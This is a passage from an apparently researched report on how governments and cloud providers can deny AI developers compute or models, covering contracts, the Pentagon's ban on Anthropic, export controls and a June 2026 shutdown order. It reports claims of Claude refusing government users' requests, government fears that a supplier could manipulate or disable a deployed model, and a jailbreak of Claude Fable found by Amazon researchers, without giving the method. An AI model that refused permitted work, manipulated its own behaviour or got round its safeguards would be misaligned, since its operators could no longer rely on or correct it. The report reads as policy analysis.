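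Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the company withdrew it. Either way, the court never ruled on whether EU sanctions entitled Microsoft to cut off an Indian company. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* quotes Microsoft as saying it was committed to its customers and in discussions with the EU.

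This is the most encouraging of the five cases for customers, because Microsoft restored service two days after the court intervened. The lawsuit may have caused that, but so may bad publicity or a second review of the sanctions by Microsoft's lawyers. Nayara was still under sanctions when its service returned, which suggests that Microsoft had initially done more than the sanctions required. The case also shows that developers may need to worry about governments other than their own and their provider's. The EU was home to neither Microsoft nor Nayara, but Microsoft does enough business in Europe to take EU sanctions seriously elsewhere.

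### Partial cut-offs

A provider can also withdraw part of a service. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, under a standing rule against mass surveillance, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

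Microsoft said it did this without looking at the customer's data. Its reviewers used financial statements, internal documents and messages, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. They also relied on The Guardian's reporting, because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A provider can evidently learn enough from its own records to single out some of a customer's subscriptions. The same ability would let a provider stop an AI developer's training cluster while leaving the developer's email and website running.

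Google also limited Meta's access only in part, but the reason was a shortage of computing capacity. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Mint's *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models*, Google told Meta around March 2026 that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* (Dent, 2026) gives the same reason for the cap. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta encouraged its staff to use the models more sparingly.

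The available evidence points to a real shortage of computing power, although Meta competes with Google in advertising and AI. Other Google customers also received less than they wanted, and Google's chief executive said a lack of computing power was limiting the cloud division's growth. Meta was reportedly affected most because it had asked for so much. But Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company had commented, according to Gândul's article on the *FT* report.

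### What Amazon's standard contract allows

The 1 June version of AWS's standard customer agreement (AWS, 2026) gives the company broad powers to stop service.

| Action | When AWS may take it | Notice | Customer's right to retrieve stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Security risk, possible legal liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment or insolvency | Immediate | No specific right during suspension |
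| Termination without cause | Any reason | 30 days | A further 30 days, if the customer has paid its bills |
| Immediate termination | To comply with the law or a government request, after losing a partner's technology, or over a ground for suspension that the customer cannot fix or has not fixed in 30 days | Immediate | None promised |

A provider could pressure a developer without finding a breach, by giving 30 days' notice and offering to withdraw it if the developer met a demand. If the provider went ahead, a developer that needs 12 weeks to move would be without those machines for nearly eight weeks. The contract would permit this, so the developer would need another legal ground to object, such as a duty on the provider to serve it.

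AWS can also end service immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders. The agreement is stricter about customers' data, which AWS may give to a government only as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. As worded, the agreement could allow AWS to end a developer's service after an informal call from an official, but not to disclose the developer's files on that basis.

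When AWS terminates a customer's contract without cause, it promises to leave the customer's data in place for 30 days, but it makes no such promise when it terminates at a government's request. A developer cut off that way would have no clear contractual right to recover a model if its only saved copies were on AWS.

AWS's terms have become somewhat more lenient since Parler's case. Parler's contract let AWS terminate immediately for any breach that justified suspension. The 2026 version gives the customer 30 days to fix a breach, if it can be fixed, before AWS can terminate on that ground. But AWS can still suspend service during those 30 days, which would stop a training run just as quickly.

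These terms apply to customers who accept the standard agreement. A developer spending billions of dollars presumably negotiates its own terms, and such contracts are rarely public. A small developer is much less likely to get longer notice or a right to retrieve its models.

### What two lost weeks would cost

A service credit is a discount a provider gives when a service is available for less of the month than promised. Apart from these credits, the AWS agreement excludes liability for unavailable service, lost profits and lost customers, except where the law forbids this. Credits are therefore likely to be the only compensation for most outages.

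In a hypothetical example, a developer pays AWS $80 million a month for a training cluster. A failure stops the run for two weeks, and the developer loses $160 million through a delayed launch, idle staff and repeated work. If the credit were 30% of the monthly bill, the developer would get back $24 million, or 15% of its loss. Even a credit for the whole month's bill would cover only half.

If AWS suspended the developer's account for the same two weeks, the developer would get no credit, because the agreement rules out credits for any period of suspension. AWS could also bill the developer for charges incurred during the suspension, up to about $37 million if the cluster's full rent continued.

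The agreement caps AWS's total liability at the previous 12 months' fees for the service concerned. In this example the cap is $960 million, six times the loss, but the agreement's exclusions rule out most of the claim regardless of the cap. Unless the governing law overrode those exclusions, the developer would probably recover little, even if it later proved that AWS had no good reason to suspend it. The prospect of paying damages therefore does little to deter a wrongful suspension.

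European customers may be better protected against these exclusions. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists a September 2025 revision that added references to legal limits on the exclusions and separate wording for customers in the EU who contract with Amazon's European subsidiary.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft made the most prominent promise to resist a government order. It said that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, including in court. It said it would make this promise legally binding by writing it into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Milward later told British members of Parliament that Microsoft was also willing to defend its government customers in American courts.

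Microsoft has fought the US government in court before, suing it four times during the Obama administration, including over customers' data. Milward argued that a company that willingly cut off customers would not stay in business for long. That commercial incentive is a good reason to expect Microsoft to fight, but it already existed when the company suspended Khan's account.

Customers could enforce less than the announcement suggests. Microsoft promised to contest an order, but it could do that and still switch the service off unless a judge put the order on hold. If Microsoft failed to sue, the customer would have to prove the resulting losses, which would mean showing that the lawsuit would probably have succeeded. The promise concerns orders to stop cloud operations in Europe, and it is unclear whether it covers an order against one company or one official. The customers whose contracts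 Microsoft promised to change do not include private AI developers.

A lawsuit also protects service only if the government obeys the court. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, pointed out that Smith had not said what would happen if the Trump administration ignored a ruling.

Microsoft's backup arrangements could therefore protect customers better than its promise to sue. It said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. In November 2025, SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in emergencies that include foreign sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). This could keep services available during a legal dispute, though without Microsoft's updates.

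SAP's agreement is for government clients, so an AI developer would have to negotiate something similar for itself. With little burden to itself, a provider with terms like AWS's could agree to end service at a government's request only under a binding order, and guarantee customers time to download saved models afterwards, where the law allows. A lawful order would still stop a training run, but the developer could use the saved models to resume it elsewhere.

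## What happened when the US government told suppliers to drop Anthropic?

On 27 February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which rented Anthropic most of its compute, also sell cloud services to the military, so on its face the announcement required them to choose between Anthropic and the military. There is no sign that either cut Anthropic's access to compute. A federal court in California blocked the ban within five weeks and struck it down in August. A narrower measure, which keeps Anthropic's products out of military contracts, remained in force in November.

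A ban like Hegseth's is a secondary boycott, which puts pressure on a target by forbidding third parties to do business with it.

### The demand and the two threats

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in place. In July 2025, the Pentagon also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

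That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

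On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That law, passed in 1950, lets the president direct companies to supply goods and services for national defence.

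The two threats rest on opposite claims about Claude, that it is too risky for the military to use and that the military cannot do without it. They make more sense as pressure, since either would have penalized Anthropic for refusing.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth's post followed about an hour later. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by then. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

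| Measure | What it ordered | Could it reach Anthropic's rented compute? | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | No | California court barred most of the agencies it sued from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic | Yes | California court struck down the ban |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excludes Anthropic from supplying national security systems | No | California court struck it down |
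| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Excludes Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and contract work | No | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Both statutes govern what the government buys, directly or through contractors. When Amazon, a contractor, rents machines to Anthropic, it is selling to Anthropic, not buying from it, so neither designation lets the Pentagon stop the rental. Hegseth claimed that power only in his post.

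Negotiations continued even though the post called the decision "final", which made it sound more like a punishment than a bargaining move. On the morning of 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The demand concerned the military's use of a finished model, not how Anthropic used its rented machines. If a cloud provider had obeyed the post during those talks, the result would have been coercive denial of compute.

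### What happened to Anthropic's compute

Hegseth's ban barred every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if the work had no military connection. In a preliminary injunction in March, the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out that, under the ban, a company using Claude to run a customer service chatbot could not have remained a defence contractor. Renting Anthropic a large training cluster is a much bigger commercial relationship.

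The ban would also have caused trouble for the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, but the military received Claude through partner companies' platforms. Read literally, the post barred those partners from dealing with Anthropic during the same six months.

The court's account of the damage mentions customers, partners and investors, but no supplier that withdrew compute:

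- Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.
- One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears about dealing with it, and investors raised similar concerns.
- Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its military-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

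These were mostly decisions by buyers of a finished model. They could have affected compute indirectly, since Anthropic pays for it with revenue and investment. But if Amazon or Google had closed a training cluster, Anthropic would have had strong reason to tell the judge, because few losses would have made a better case for an emergency order. Anthropic's silence about any such closure is fairly good evidence that none happened.

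At least one big cloud provider, Microsoft, took Anthropic's side in court. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) mentions a brief on behalf of Microsoft about temporarily blocking the designation. Microsoft sells access to Claude on its cloud.

The government soon backed away from the ban. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that government lawyers argued in court that the order had "no legal effect". According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also told the California court that the directives did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

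A provider could not have counted on that in the first days of March. Hegseth never withdrew the post, and at the March hearing government counsel would not agree to an order blocking it, saying the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Several law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Even if the threat had no legal force, the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have punished a provider that wanted more government business by quietly giving the next contract to someone else.

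### Why the California court struck down the ban

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and decided the case on 27 August without a trial, because the main facts were undisputed.

Lin's ruling on the secondary boycott matters most for compute. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to forbid all business with Anthropic. It argued that the court had nothing to review, since he could not have meant to order something beyond his powers. Lin replied that the post came from the secretary himself, took effect at once and contained no exceptions. Any company that worked with both the government and Anthropic before the injunction would have violated the post's terms. She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an order unreviewable, courts could not review the orders that most needed review.

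That reasoning would help a developer whose cloud provider receives a similar threat, because the government could not avoid court review by admitting that it had no power to make the threat. But the ruling comes from one trial court and does not bind other judges.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Anthropic had argued in public about how the government should use AI. In their posts, Trump and Hegseth attacked its "woke" politics and "arrogance", and in its risk memo the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

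The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, which implied that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms.

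This part of the ruling is persuasive about the posts but less so about the original threat. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop talking to journalists. He might well have carried out some version of the threat against a company that had said less in public, though the contract dispute alone less easily explains a ban on all commercial dealings.

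The breadth of the ban also weakened the government's defence. Courts give the government more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because punishing other companies for unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have lost even if it had applied.

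On due process, she held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before taking away its right to compete for federal work and labelling it a security threat. A hearing could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The Pentagon would test any replacement before deploying it. The government showed no emergency that justified acting before it heard from the company.

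The designation under § 3252 failed for separate reasons. Congress passed that law in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them. Lin read it as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic, and it was ready one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

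Lin permanently blocked the measures. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) describe the order as a final judgment that vacated the designation. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The government's case

A military has good reasons to avoid a supplier whose terms could limit its operations. Commanders need to know before a mission that their software will do what they ask. AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and tests can't cover every situation that might arise in a war. A supplier that objects to certain missions may also train those objections into the next version. At a hearing in March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington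 Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for military decisions, which also bears on who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

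Cancelling Anthropic's own contract might not have solved the problem, because another contractor could build Claude into a system it sold to the Pentagon. The government therefore has a reason to exclude a supplier from subcontracts too. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with this, because they already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

These are all reasons to keep Claude out of military systems. Anthropic had not resisted that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But these reasons don't explain why Amazon should stop renting machines to Anthropic for its commercial work, and the government eventually stopped defending that part of the ban.

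### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower designation

A different court heard the challenge to the § 4713 designation because, under the statute, such challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" showed Congress meant malicious acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product, not why. The majority therefore treated training Claude to refuse tasks as manipulation, even though Judge Gregory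 Katsas, who wrote its opinion, accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

The majority cited Claude's past refusals of government users' requests and a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. Neither shows much about Claude's reliability in military systems. The refusals that Lin examined involved a civilian health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. By the time of the appeal, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic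 trained the model and could supply updates.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaints. The Pentagon had not given the advance notice that the statute normally requires, but the majority called this a harmless error, Mondaq reports. It held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards satisfied the Constitution.

On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The wording of the two statutes explains why the courts disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they drew such different conclusions about the government's motive, although Lin was also reviewing two hostile public posts that the Washington court was not.

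Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

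Her objection seems strong, because every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any of them could qualify under the majority's reading if the Pentagon disliked those refusals. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the decision for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

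The designation that survived is much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Mondaq's analysis, it applies contract by contract, to products a company supplies to the Pentagon or uses in its work for the Pentagon. A contractor can keep using Claude elsewhere in its business. By the same logic, a cloud provider can rent compute to Anthropic and sell other services to the military.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It challenged the majority's reading of the statute, its treatment of the missing notice, its due process ruling and its handling of the evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026),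 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How long protection took

| Date in 2026 | Days since Hegseth's post | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 10 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | 27 | Lin issues the preliminary injunction |
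| 2 April | 34 | The injunction takes effect |
| 8 April | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation |
| 27 August | 181 | Lin strikes down the ban and the § 3252 designation |
| 25 September | 210 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation |

Lin delayed the start of the injunction by a week, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* recounts. If the providers had obeyed Hegseth at once, Anthropic could have gone nearly five weeks without most of its compute before a court lifted the ban. That is less than half the 12 weeks the developer in the earlier example needed to switch providers, but long enough to stop a training run and drive customers away.

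Even then, the injunction would not by itself have restored Anthropic's access to compute, because it restrained only the government, not Amazon or Google. A provider that had already dropped Anthropic could have refused to resume service unless its contract required it. In practice, Anthropic's protection in March depended on its providers not rushing to comply with a doubtful order.

The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene early. In its April order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. The court would presumably have given more weight to the loss of all Anthropic's compute than to the loss of military customers, but the government would still have had an advantage if it invoked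 the same war.

A foreign developer would have a weaker case. The limits on a secretary's statutory powers do not depend on the target's nationality, but Lin noted that foreign actors often lack due process rights in the United States. Some foreign companies that do business there have them. In August the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back but left the label in place in the meantime.

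These rulings protect a developer from a ban that no statute authorises, but they offer much less protection where Congress has given the government a relevant power, as it has under the export-control law behind the June 2026 directive.

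## Can export controls be used to switch off rented compute?

US export law does not clearly let the government stop a cloud provider from renting machines to a foreign developer. The Commerce Department has held since 2009 that supplying a cloud service is not an export. The department can still refuse chips to data centres that serve certain customers, as it began to do in November 2026, and a Senate bill would let it control rentals directly. In June 2026 it used existing export law to make Anthropic take two finished models offline within hours. A similar order to a cloud provider could probably cut off a developer's compute just as fast.

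### Why renting a chip is not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and what for. For example, a company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip to China, but has often not needed one to export it to a data centre in Southeast Asia. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

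BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it announced a general rule.

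When a Chinese developer rents a chip in Indonesia, the chip stays in Indonesia. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises three BIS advisory opinions on remote use. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers make with it. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that letting customers run software in the cloud, without downloading it, does not export the software. Each opinion concerned particular facts, but the cloud industry has relied on all three.

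Chinese developers could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

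### Controlling the chips instead

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to limit where chips could go in the first place. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under a US arms embargo got almost none, and every other country faced a cap on the computing power it could import. The rule also put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control, the first time any model weights had been controlled. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model.

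The caps would have limited how much compute developers in most of the world could rent close to home, and allies in the middle tier objected. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Commerce did not enforce it for the next 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it on 16 November 2026, when it issued a narrower rule aimed at remote access.

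Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that rents large amounts of compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading developer uses. Commercial recommender systems, such as ones that suggest products to shoppers, are exempt.

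This gives the United States an indirect way to deny compute. The rule controls chip deliveries, so a data centre could presumably keep serving a Chinese developer on machines it already has. But an operator that wants more chips may have to drop the developer. The effect resembles Hegseth's attempted boycott of Anthropic, except that Congress has given Commerce authority over the chips. The rule is not currently coercive denial, because the developer cannot regain access by meeting a demand. Washington could later offer to relax the rule in exchange for something else.

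Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, license and punish under the 2018 Act.

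The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of an item that is under US export jurisdiction and located elsewhere. The definition includes negligent access, although the bill leaves the standard of intent for criminal liability unchanged. The definition applies if the commerce secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

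The bill's text is not limited to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, although Representative Baumgartner described it that way during the House debate. The bill would cover a French developer renting Amazon machines in Virginia if the secretary found a serious risk.

U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), known as S. 3519, is much narrower.

| Clause | House bill | Senate bill |
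|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including foreign subsidiaries of their companies |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Services | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure on which customers run their own software |
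| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Also outside the United States |
| Risk test | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years |

The Senate bill's examples of serious risks include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automates hacking or evades human control. Its risk test could be hard to apply to a new customer, because the phrase "has demonstrated" seems to require evidence of danger from existing use.

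In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS, a think tank that supports the legislation, also argues that the Senate bill leaves out some relevant services. A developer that could not rent bare machines might train the same model through a managed service, in which the provider also supplies the software, so IAPS recommends adding those services to the bill. It reads the House bill as broad enough to cover access to finished models too. On that reading, the House bill could authorise denying access to both compute and finished models, while the Senate bill mainly concerns compute.

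Neither bill would cut anyone off by itself, because BIS would first have to decide which items and customers need licences. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) judged in July that the proposal had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

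At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down without giving details of the threat, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either of two models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

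Over the weekend, Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority, his evidence and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

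Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, letting a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. He kept Fable restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

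In the meantime Anthropic had trained an extra filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

The directive removed access to two models but did not restrict compute, so Anthropic continued to run its other models on its rented machines. Developers who had built products on Fable lost that service, sometimes mid-task, but kept their own compute.

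It is less clear whether the directive was coercive. The demand concerned the safety of the models themselves, as in ordinary rule enforcement. But Commerce had published no rule for Anthropic to follow, and the settlement went beyond the jailbreak. Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the controls if the company broke those promises. The government had a security reason for acting, but it also used the shutdown to gain influence over future models.

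### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also rented compute to Anthropic, sold its models through AWS and developed competing models, called Nova. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides of the dispute, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled for another subject, and they urged him to raise it with Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

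Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fortune could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

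Amazon's motives are hard to infer from its commercial interests. It stood to lose money on its investment and on cloud sales while Anthropic's best model was offline, but Anthropic is also a competitor. None of these accounts describes Amazon restricting Anthropic's compute or inspecting its rented machines. The researchers found the jailbreak by prompting the model. Even so, a developer has to consider that its cloud provider may take concerns about its models to the government.

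### The security case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had worried about this before Fable's release. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, but Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls.

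David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only minor software flaws. Its later tests showed that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

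Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. If they are right, the ban on Fable denied foreign intelligence services little that they could not get elsewhere. The best remaining argument for the ban is that someone might soon have found a broader jailbreak, which would have exposed much more of Mythos's ability. Anthropic itself expected people to find such jailbreaks eventually.

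### Was the directive lawful?

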